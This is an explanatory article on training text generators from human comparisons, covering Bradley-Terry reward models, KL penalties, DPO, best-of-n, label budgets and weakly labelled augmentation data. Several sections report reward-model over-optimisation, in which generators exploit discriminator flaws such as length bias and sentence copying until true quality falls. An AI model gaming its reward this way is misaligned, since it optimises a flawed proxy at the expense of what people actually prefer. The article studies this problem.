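# Training text generators from few human comparisons: weakly labelled extra data and the risk of diluting what people preferred

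## How do human comparisons of two texts shape a generator?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for fitting a language model to what people prefer when nobody can write the preference down as a formula. People read two texts produced for the same prompt and pick the better one. Each pick is a comparison. Developers train a second model, the discriminator, to predict these picks, then use its predictions to change what the first model, the generator, writes. In reinforcement learning, the generator is called the policy. Most of the literature calls the discriminator a reward model when it scores each text separately.

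The method became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still under revision in November 2026) divides the work after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training deals mostly with style and with qualities that are hard to quantify, so it has no answer key and relies on human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Developers therefore often add training pairs that no person has judged.

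### One pair of summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips for his first ever date. The next day, he will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. Summary A, which he wrote himself, begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and then asks what to bring and do. Summary B comes from a generator already trained on human comparisons. It mentions the first ever date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves, and ends with an unnecessary "Thanks!"

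B is closer to the facts (he had had a girlfriend for three years, but says they never actually dated) and A is shorter, so reasonable people could disagree about which is better. If an annotator picks B, the post, the two summaries and the answer "B" go into a dataset. That answer is a human label.

Human comparisons are noisy evidence. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators carefully, but the annotators still agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

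### Why ask for a comparison and not a mark out of ten?

People score texts unreliably, because some are more generous than others and the same person's standards drift over an afternoon. Scores can still seem more informative than comparisons, since a score can take many values while a comparison yields a single bit, and two scores also show which text was rated higher.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested scoring against comparing on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They set seven tasks, each for 100 workers, and randomly assigned every worker to a scoring version or a comparing version. They then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two scores was higher. Direct comparisons contained fewer errors in all seven tasks and took less time. When workers judged distances between cities, the error rate was 17%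 for direct comparisons and 46% for scores, and the median worker took 84 seconds to compare and 305 seconds to score.

The task closest to judging prose was rating advertising taglines, where the gap in error nearly disappeared (29% against 31%). Error here means disagreement among workers, since taglines have no right answer. So for text, speed and consistent use of the scale are stronger reasons to use comparisons than any large gain in accuracy. Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough to make up for the lost information.

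Experience with language models supports this. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found early on that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Their annotators chose the best of four texts at a time, so each reading of the prompt covered more candidates.

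### Why not let people steer the generator directly?

The generator needs far more feedback than people can give. Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human comparisons for each of two styles, happy and vividly descriptive, in which they wanted a model to continue passages from novels. The reinforcement learning run then went through two million continuations, each of which needed a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that contractors took three to five seconds per answer when comparing one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. At that pace, two million answers would take more than 1,600 hours, and reading takes longer than watching a clip.

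The discriminator generalises from people's answers to thousands of questions and can then score millions of texts using only computation. Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on under 1% of their agents' interactions and estimated that their method reduced the human feedback needed by roughly a thousandfold. In the novel-continuation experiment, annotators preferred the adjusted model's text to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. This is a large effect from 5,000 answers, though these styles were easy to recognise.

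### From a pick to a score

To build the discriminator, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model already trained on summaries and added a final layer that outputs one number, the score $s$. What connects scores to picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer B to A depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma(s_B - s_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

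The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' Elo points to estimate who will win. Equal scores correspond to a 50% preference for each summary, and an 80% preference for B corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. Adding ten points to both summaries' scores doesn't change the predicted preference, so a score has no meaning by itself.

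Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all comparisons, where $w$ is the text the annotator picked and $l$ the one they passed over:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

If the discriminator initially gives A and B the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will choose B. When the annotator does choose B, the loss is 0.69 and the training step raises B's score relative to A's. The strength of that push is one minus the probability the discriminator gave to the actual answer, here 0.5. Once B's score is 1.39 higher than A's, another vote for B gives a loss of only 0.22 and widens the gap with strength 0.2, while a vote for A gives a loss of 1.61 and narrows the gap with strength 0.8. If 80 of 100 annotators choose B, the learned gap is 1.39, because the opposing pushes balance there, with 80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8 both equal to 16.

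The model places all texts for a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also predicts that people will choose the lower-scored text less and less often, and eventually almost never, as the gap in scores grows, whereas tired annotators misclick at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues addressed the second problem by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

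### Three ways to use the result

The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The generator writes n texts, the discriminator scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This leaves the generator unchanged, but it has to write n texts for every request.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. It writes a text, receives a reward, and shifts towards texts that earn more. The reward is the discriminator's score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

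$$R(y) = s(y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for text $y$, $p(y)$ is the generator's current probability for it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalized. The logarithm, averaged over the generator's own texts, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its texts similar to those the discriminator was trained on, where the discriminator's scores are meaningful.

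The second reason matters because a discriminator only approximates people's judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of humans, trained smaller discriminators on its judgements, and optimised generators against those discriminators. The large model's score first rose and later fell, even as the smaller discriminators' scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty did not improve the result at a given amount of drift. It acted much like stopping early, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. If that holds generally, the penalty limits how far the generator is optimised against a faulty discriminator but does not correct the discriminator's faults. How much drift to allow then depends on how many comparisons the discriminator was trained on, and Aouad, El Gadarri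 and Farias (2026) derive this relation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

Reinforcement learning with this penalty has a known best solution. The ideal generator gives each text its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its score:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write either beach summary and the gap is still 1.39, then with $\beta = 1$ the ideal generator writes B four times as often as A, which matches the 80–20 split among the annotators. The ratio rises to 16 to 1 with $\beta = 0.5$, and to about a million to one with $\beta = 0.1$, a value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries (on rescaled scores). A low penalty on drift therefore turns a moderate majority into near-certainty, and it amplifies a mistake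 in the score in the same way.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate discriminator. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around. If the ideal generator follows from the scores, then the scores can be read off the ideal generator:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

$Z$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible text. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there $Z$ cancels. Putting the generator being trained in place of the ideal one gives a loss that uses nothing except the pairs and the two models' probabilities:

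$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(w)}{p_0(w)} - \beta \log \frac{p(l)}{p_0(l)}\right)$$

For the beach post, one training step makes B more likely and A less likely, and the step is larger the more wrongly the generator currently ranks the two. The generator is in effect its own discriminator, so a label in the dataset changes it directly, whether the label is right or wrong.

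Best-of-n reaches the same optimum only approximately. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that it approaches that optimum as texts grow long, provided the model draws every token (a word or piece of a word) independently of the others, which no real language model does. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extended the proof in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* to models in which each token depends on the ones just before it. They also showed that, for outputs of a single token, the match is exact only if the scores follow one particular exponential distribution, which a finite vocabulary cannot produce.

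*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes drawing one of the n texts at random, with probability proportional to $e^{s/\beta}$, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. This change brings the result closer to the optimum, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Gao and colleagues computed the drift of ordinary best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 1.84 for 16 samples. That formula is an upper limit, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case where the gap between the formula and the true drift grows without bound. In the extreme case, a generator that always writes the same text does not drift at all, however many copies the discriminator has to choose from.

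### Preferred text and human-written text

The word "discriminator" has an older meaning that can cause confusion. In generative adversarial networks, which date from 2014, the discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. Nobody has to label the texts by hand, because the developer knows where each one came from. But this trains the generator to resemble existing human writing. A discriminator of this kind trained on the beach summaries would learn to favour A, because a person wrote it.

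People often disagree with that ranking. Annotators preferred the summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' best-known model to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. These figures overstate the model's quality, because it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their annotators more closely, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model still beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time. Whether a person wrote a text is therefore a poor substitute for whether people prefer it. The copying also points to a risk with the other kind of discriminator, which learns whatever shortcuts its annotators take.

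### Labels that no person gave

If no annotator sees the beach post, the developer could still use a rule to label it. The rule "prefer the longer summary" picks B, which has 28 words to A's 21, while "prefer what a person wrote" picks A. Both choices are weak labels, which come from a rule, the way the texts were made, or a model, rather than from asking a person. Since these two labels differ, at least one must differ from what a given annotator would have said.

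Alternatively, the developer could train a discriminator on a few thousand human labels, use it to score A and B, and record the higher-scoring text as though an annotator had chosen it. A weak label from a model trained on the human labels is called a pseudo-label. It reflects the annotators' preferences indirectly, along with any errors the discriminator makes.

Adding such pairs to the human-labelled ones is called augmentation. The noise rate is the share of labels that differ from what the people in question would have answered. The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Random errors are unrelated to the texts' features, while systematic errors recur for texts with a certain feature, as when a length rule keeps favouring padded summaries. The Bradley-Terry loss treats both kinds of error the same way as an annotator's considered choice. With 5,000 human labels and 50,000 weak ones,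 ten of every eleven labels are weak, and they influence the final scores in that proportion unless the developer weights them differently.

If those votes mostly agree with people, the discriminator can learn from far more prompts and kinds of text than annotators could have covered. But votes that tend to favour the wrong text can dilute the human labels, weakening or even reversing a preference that was clear in them. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that mixing a few human labels with many AI-made ones does not in general correct the AI's biases, and may reinforce them.

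## How much can a few thousand human comparisons teach?

Developers add weak labels because they expect to have too few human ones. How many human comparisons are enough depends heavily on the task. A few thousand can teach a generator to write in a style that appeared in its pretraining data. For general quality, a discriminator is still improving slowly after tens of thousands of comparisons, and its scores are reliable only for texts fairly similar to those that people compared.

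### A style needs fewer labels than a summary

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, to continue passages from novels in a happy or descriptive style. Versions trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 human choices performed almost equally well. Against the 20,000-choice version, the 5,000-choice version won 48% of contests for happiness and 47% for descriptiveness. Results worsened only below 5,000 choices, and for happiness even 2,500 produced good text.

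They also tried a reward that needed no new labels, using a classifier of Amazon reviews to estimate how positive a text was. In 77% of cases, annotators preferred the generator trained on 5,000 human choices to the one trained with the classifier. Positive reviews and happy fiction have a lot in common, but evidently not enough for the classifier to replace those human choices.

The figure of 5,000 understates the human work. Each label was a choice among four texts, which can carry up to two bits of information, compared with at most one for a choice between two. The count also leaves out the test questions used to find reliable workers, which can easily outnumber the labels in a short training run.

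Ziegler and colleagues suggest that learning a style takes so little data because pretrained models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. The discriminator is built from such a model, so the labels mostly have to show which of its existing distinctions matters.

Summaries were harder. Ziegler and colleagues trained generators on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 human preference labels, but people did not consistently prefer the models trained on more labels. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label one 79% of the time but lost to the 30,000-label one 60% of the time. Each result compares single training runs, so chance may explain much of this inconsistency. The 60,000-label models also lost narrowly to a program that outputs the first three sentences of the source.

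The generators had mainly learned from the labels to copy. They lifted whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Copying kept most of their summaries accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news, against 6 of 30 in each case for the untrained model). Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the quality of their labels had limited their results more than the quantity.

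### What the next ten thousand labels add

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their annotators more closely and measured the value of extra data. They trained discriminators of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

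Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore gained a little over three points. Another 1.1 points would have required 64,000 more human comparisons, and the first 64,000 had already taken annotators thousands of hours.

Still, the 6.7-billion-parameter discriminator learned some fine distinctions from a set of this size. When annotators made small edits to improve a summary, it picked the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it picked the original 97.2% of the time. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with annotators on 66.5% of pairs, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66.9%).

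The discriminator's main weakness was a bias towards long texts. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people favoured the edit 76.4% of the time, but the discriminator picked it only 62.6% of the time. The discriminator developed this bias even though its training set contained no weak labels.

### Sixty-four ratings from one person

*NANO* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) used far fewer labels, though these were ratings of single sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, not comparisons. Two annotators each trained their own copy of a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 to complete openings such as "This hotel is very awesome because". Each annotator rated 64 sentences, 16 in each of four rounds, and then both rated new sentences from both copies.

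On the hotel opening, the second annotator's average rating rose from 2.69 for the untrained model to 4.92 for the copy they had trained. The other annotator's copy scored 4.54, so most of the gain came from an idea of hotel praise that the two shared. Their tastes diverged more on the opening "Surprisingly," where the second annotator gave the untrained model 2.00, the other annotator's copy 2.04 and their own copy 2.86. Sixty-four labels captured some personal taste, at least for two people who completed one kind of sentence at a time and then graded the results themselves.

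Spreading the labels over several rounds made a large difference. In a further test, Fan and colleagues steered the generator towards a topic or a positive tone, either with all the labels in one batch or with the same number in rounds, retraining after each:

| Target | Labels | Share on target, one batch | Share on target, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 22 | 68% | 90% |
| Space | 82 | 79% | 89% |
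| Military | 82 | 77% | 99% |
| Positive tone | 88 | 55% | 94% |

In later rounds, people rate text from an already improved generator, so more of the sentences are good examples of the target. Ziegler and colleagues also found that newer labels helped with summaries. About 65% of the time, annotators preferred a generator trained with labels on its own latest output to one trained only with labels on the original model's output. The newer labels made no difference for the two styles.

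### Is there a minimum?

In a 2022 study, Gao and colleagues trained discriminators with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to judge answers to a broad range of instructions. A large reward model supplied the labels in place of people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, discriminators of every size did barely better than chance. With more, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

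Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better result than one, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better one, so the problem was not too few training steps. Larger discriminators did not pass the threshold noticeably sooner, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup.

The figure of 2,000 applies to a task in which the discriminator must judge code, advice and stories by different standards. A narrower task can need far fewer labels, as when 22 ratings were enough to keep GPT-2 on the subject of politics. But if a developer trains a discriminator on 1,000 human labels for the mixed task and then uses it to label 50,000 more pairs, the new labels may be no better than random.

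### True quality peaks, then falls

A discriminator that predicts held-out comparisons well can still fail as a guide, because optimisation seeks out the texts that it overrates. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to this over-optimisation. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current generator and the starting one. The true score gained is then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

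Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation sets in (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty). The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen back to zero. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

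Random error in the scores would not produce such a fall. Suppose the discriminator's score equals true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of score brings, on average, this much true quality:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is illusory, but quality never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to texts outside the range of the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better within that range, the discriminator may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping.

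More comparisons raised the true scores and made them fall less as optimisation continued. The same rise and fall appears when real people judge the output. Stiennon and colleagues optimised a series of generators increasingly hard against an early discriminator and had annotators compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but then got worse, until the discriminator's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

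Fresh labels can postpone the fall in the true score. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final true score rises by $\beta d \log k$ if people supply new comparisons at $k$ evenly spaced points during training. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, an assumption they did not test.

### How the peak rises with more labels

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the number of comparisons to $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues reported a rule linking the number of comparisons to the height of the peak. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators and trained discriminators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. For each discriminator, they recorded the best true score that best-of-n selection reached.

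Their theory starts from a counting argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ texts. If every text's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other text, so the most that anyone can do is pick the best of those $2M$. The best of $N$ such draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the average, which leads to a ceiling on the gain:

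$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the drift allowed from the starting model, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ is the share of all texts that could answer a given prompt. In the most generous case, $p = 1$, the ceiling is 4.3 standard deviations for 5,000 comparisons and 4.8 for 50,000. The formula also implies that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

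The argument leaves out generalisation from one text to similar ones, which is what a discriminator is meant to do. Yet the measured peaks followed the predicted shape closely. For the smallest discriminator, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, and would match the steady gain per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues saw. On the fitted curve, going from 4,800 to 38,400 comparisons raises the peak 88% as much as going from 600 to 4,800 did, but requires eight times as many extra comparisons.

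The results follow one smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards, so a sharp threshold at 2,000 is unlikely in these newer models. However, each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

The shape also persisted under heavy label noise. One version drew the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them relative to the noiseless labels. Such flips happen mostly between texts of nearly equal quality, so they are mild errors. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

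### What developers budget for now

Current advice is to collect far more than a few thousand comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 100,000 to 500,000 pairs for a general discriminator, with three annotators per pair, and estimates a price of $2 to $5 per comparison. At those rates, 5,000 comparisons cost $10,000 to $25,000, and 500,000 cost $1 million to $2.5 million. These figures are rules of thumb that haven't been tested by experiment, but they help explain why *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) still calls the cost of human labels a heavy bottleneck.

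More preference data doesn't help much by itself. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers gathered almost all the popular preference datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, then trained a discriminator on each dataset and another on all of them combined. None outperformed the discriminator trained on the team's own curated mixture.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

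If labels are expensive, it makes sense to collect them for pairs whose answers the discriminator can't already predict. This is active selection, a form of active learning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the gap between two scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that people choose the first text. This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split, so an answer about a close pair gives almost three times as much information.

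A discriminator may predict 50% because it hasn't learned what people think or because people are divided. Asking people for more comparisons is worthwhile in the first case but only confirms the tie in the second. Close pairs also produce the least reliable labels. In the project of Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest kind of pair and 65% on the hardest, two varied samples from the same generator.

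One remedy is to train several discriminators and have people compare the pairs on which they disagree. The discriminators should all predict about 50% for a tie of a kind they have seen before, so pairs like that would not be chosen. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues proposed active selection for text when labels are collected in batches, but did not try it.

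*RightDiff* (2026) uses a related idea. It used 50,000 of about 109,000 labelled pairs for a first round of training. For reinforcement learning, it then kept only 5,000 pairs that the discriminator had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This drops the pairs the discriminator almost always got right and those it almost always got wrong, some of which may be mislabelled. The selection requires existing labels, so it saves computation but not human effort. Developers can also send the hard pairs to people and the rest to a machine judge.

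### People disagree, and sometimes with themselves

Ziegler and colleagues labelled some of their own four-way choices and agreed with one another 62% of the time on happiness and 61% on Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25%, so they covered roughly half the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed on 73% of two-way choices, where guessing would give 50%, so they covered a similar 46% of the distance. The hired annotators differed more between the two projects. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on 38% of happiness choices and 46% of summaries, according to the table in the paper's appendix (its main text gives these figures for agreement between authors and annotators). They covered 17% and 28% of the distance, while Stiennon and colleagues' annotators, who agreed 72% of the time, covered 44%.

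Averaging helps with disagreement of this kind. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority answer of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still collected mostly one answer per pair, to cover more pairs. Discarding labels that annotators gave with low confidence did not help; these were less useful than confident labels but still better than nothing.

This is in tension with the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* to discard pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree. With three annotators, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If any two annotators agree 72% of the time, it discards 42% of the data, and close calls are the most likely to be discarded.

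Some human judgments may express no preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite survey research going back to the 1960s that found people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference and another 32% reflected a preference made up on the spot.

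Those percentages describe 44 cases picked for their inconsistency, so they are weak evidence of how common empty answers are. The data are also ratings on a 100-point scale, and people are less consistent when rating than when comparing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and worse texts probably reflect stable preferences.

Their result is more worrying on a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores could be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the link is real, averaging over more raters of the same kind would not remove it.

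Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another error that averaging would not remove. Annotators who work for long periods under stress or with disturbing material might come to favour immediately comforting answers, for example. If 20% of labels come from people in such a state, and that state raises their probability of choosing the comforting text by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for it rises from 50% to 53%. The learned scores of the two texts then differ by 0.12. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the ideal generator writes the comforting text 3.3 times as often as the other.

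The numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that the effect occurs in preference data. They reason mainly from reports on content moderation and propose ways to test the idea, such as looking for drift within work sessions. Stiennon and colleagues checked for gradual drift by repeating one kind of comparison in most batches, and the answers stayed roughly constant. But their annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts under close supervision, which is very different from the conditions Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have in mind.

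The copying that Ziegler and colleagues' annotators rewarded is a better-documented case of systematic human error.

A human label records what one person chose on one occasion, so it is the truth only in a limited sense. The noise rate of a weak label depends on whether it is compared with that person's choice, the majority choice of annotators, or what people would choose after careful thought. Suppose two people agree on 72% of pairs. A model that always gave the majority's answer would then match a single person's label on between 72% and 83% of pairs, and would look wrong on the rest. The upper figure holds if people split in the same proportion on every pair, and the lower if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the others. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* can count 68% to 75% accuracy as good, and why it treats higher figures as a likely sign that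 the discriminator has learned annotators' quirks.

A more reasonable way to judge weak labels is to compare how often they match a new person's answer with how often a second person's answers do. Labels that pass this test can still do harm if their mistakes all favour the same feature.

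## How can pairs be labelled without asking anyone?

Developers can label a pair of texts without asking anyone if they know something that hints at which one is better. They may know that a person wrote one of them, that one drew more votes on a website, or that one came from a larger model. They can also write a rule or ask a language model to judge. Every such label relies on an assumption. When the assumption fails, it often fails for a whole class of texts, so the errors are systematic.

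### Human over machine, late over early

In 2020, computer-generated stories were poor enough that whether a person or a computer wrote a story was a reasonable guide to its quality. Zhou and Xu (2020), in *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation*, used authorship to train a discriminator for stories and small talk. They started from BERT, a 2018 language model designed to analyse text, and gave it a prompt along with two texts. It could answer that the first was better, the second was better, or the two were indistinguishable.

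To make training pairs, Zhou and Xu labelled a human text as better than a generated one. They labelled two human texts, or two texts from the same version of a generator, as a tie. By their count, 1,000 human and 1,000 generated texts can form almost two million pairs.

These pairs teach the discriminator that all generated texts are equally good, which does not help it compare two generators. So Zhou and Xu added pairs of texts from different checkpoints (copies of a generator saved during training) and labelled the text from the later checkpoint as better. But a generator does not improve steadily, and can get worse once it starts to overfit its training data. To limit wrong labels, they paired only checkpoints at least 10% of the training run apart, and never paired two from near the end. They trained the discriminator first on pairs from the checkpoints furthest apart, whose texts are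 easiest to tell apart, and then on pairs from closer ones.

Finally, they fine-tuned the discriminator on human judgements of 40 additional texts. To test it, they compared its ranking of generators with ratings that 20 graduate students had given to generated texts. The table shows the rank correlations for everyday dialogue, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Version of the discriminator | Correlation with people |
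|---|---|
| Complete | 0.764 |
| Without checkpoint pairs | 0.728 |
| Without human-over-machine pairs | 0.697 |
| Without human labels | 0.602 |
| Without the option of a tie | 0.557 |

The human judgements covered only 40 texts, yet leaving them out hurt the discriminator more than leaving out either kind of weak label. This may be partly because they came last in training, so the weak labels could not overwrite them. Even without them, the discriminator did better than ADEM, an earlier scoring model trained on human ratings (0.541), and far better than BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference (0.217). Zhou and Xu give no margins of error for the table, so the order of neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

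The discriminator was used to choose between generators, not to train one. It identified the best training settings in 8 of 10 trials and the best moment to stop training in 9 of 10. BLEU identified the best settings in 2 trials and the best stopping point in 3.

Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, used a similar discriminator to reward a generator. The generator received a positive reward when a new sentence beat one of its own earlier sentences, a negative reward when it lost, and zero for a tie. An ordinary adversarial discriminator rejects almost everything a weak generator writes, which gives the generator little to learn from, but its own earlier sentences are easier to beat. The labels again came partly from assuming that text from late in training is better than text from early on. In a synthetic test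 with 20-word sequences, the method reached an error score of 7.71, compared with 9.05 after ordinary training and 8.42 for the best of three older adversarial methods.

Both assumptions have become less reliable. Annotators preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones in 2019 and 2020, so labelling the human text as better would have mislabelled most of those pairs. Labelling later checkpoints as better suits a generator that is learning to imitate good text. Once a generator has over-optimised against a discriminator, however, those labels also favour text that the discriminator scores too highly.

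### Votes and reverted edits

People leave millions of judgements on public websites for their own reasons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic used these judgements as weak labels in a method they called preference model pretraining. The preference model trains first on a large set of these labels, then on a small set of comparisons for the target task.

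Most of the pairs, 5.8 million, came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Askell and colleagues scored each answer as $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. They then paired answers with different scores. Answers with 5 to 10 upvotes all score 3, so small differences in votes produce no label. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better. The 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia came from edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored section labelled better than the vandalised one.

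The vandalism labels are probably almost always right, but a discriminator trained on them only learns to tell an encyclopedia article from a damaged one. Votes reflect finer distinctions, but a comment can also gain votes for being early or funny.

Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned their discriminators on seven tasks, including the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues and several sets of ethical questions. With only 500 pairs per task, pretraining significantly raised the average accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, it helped these models less. Smaller models did not appear to benefit. The weak labels therefore helped more when there were fewer human labels, even though Stack Exchange answers have little in common with the final tasks.

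The form of the weak labels also mattered. Askell and colleagues split each pair, "A is better than B", into two simpler judgements: that the tag "good" fits A better than "bad", and that "bad" fits B better than "good". When the discriminator was then trained on 500 task-specific pairs, this version raised accuracy by 5% more than ordinary pairs did, and with 5,000 it raised accuracy by 2% more. They attribute this to the discriminator learning a detailed ranking from ordinary pairs, which it then has to unlearn if the new task ranks texts differently.

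They tested this idea on 676 made-up symbols with an arbitrary ranking. They pretrained discriminators on versions of the ranking scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then trained them on the true ranking. The more scrambled the pretraining ranking was, the more true comparisons a discriminator needed afterwards. Past a certain amount of scrambling, pretraining was worse than no pretraining.

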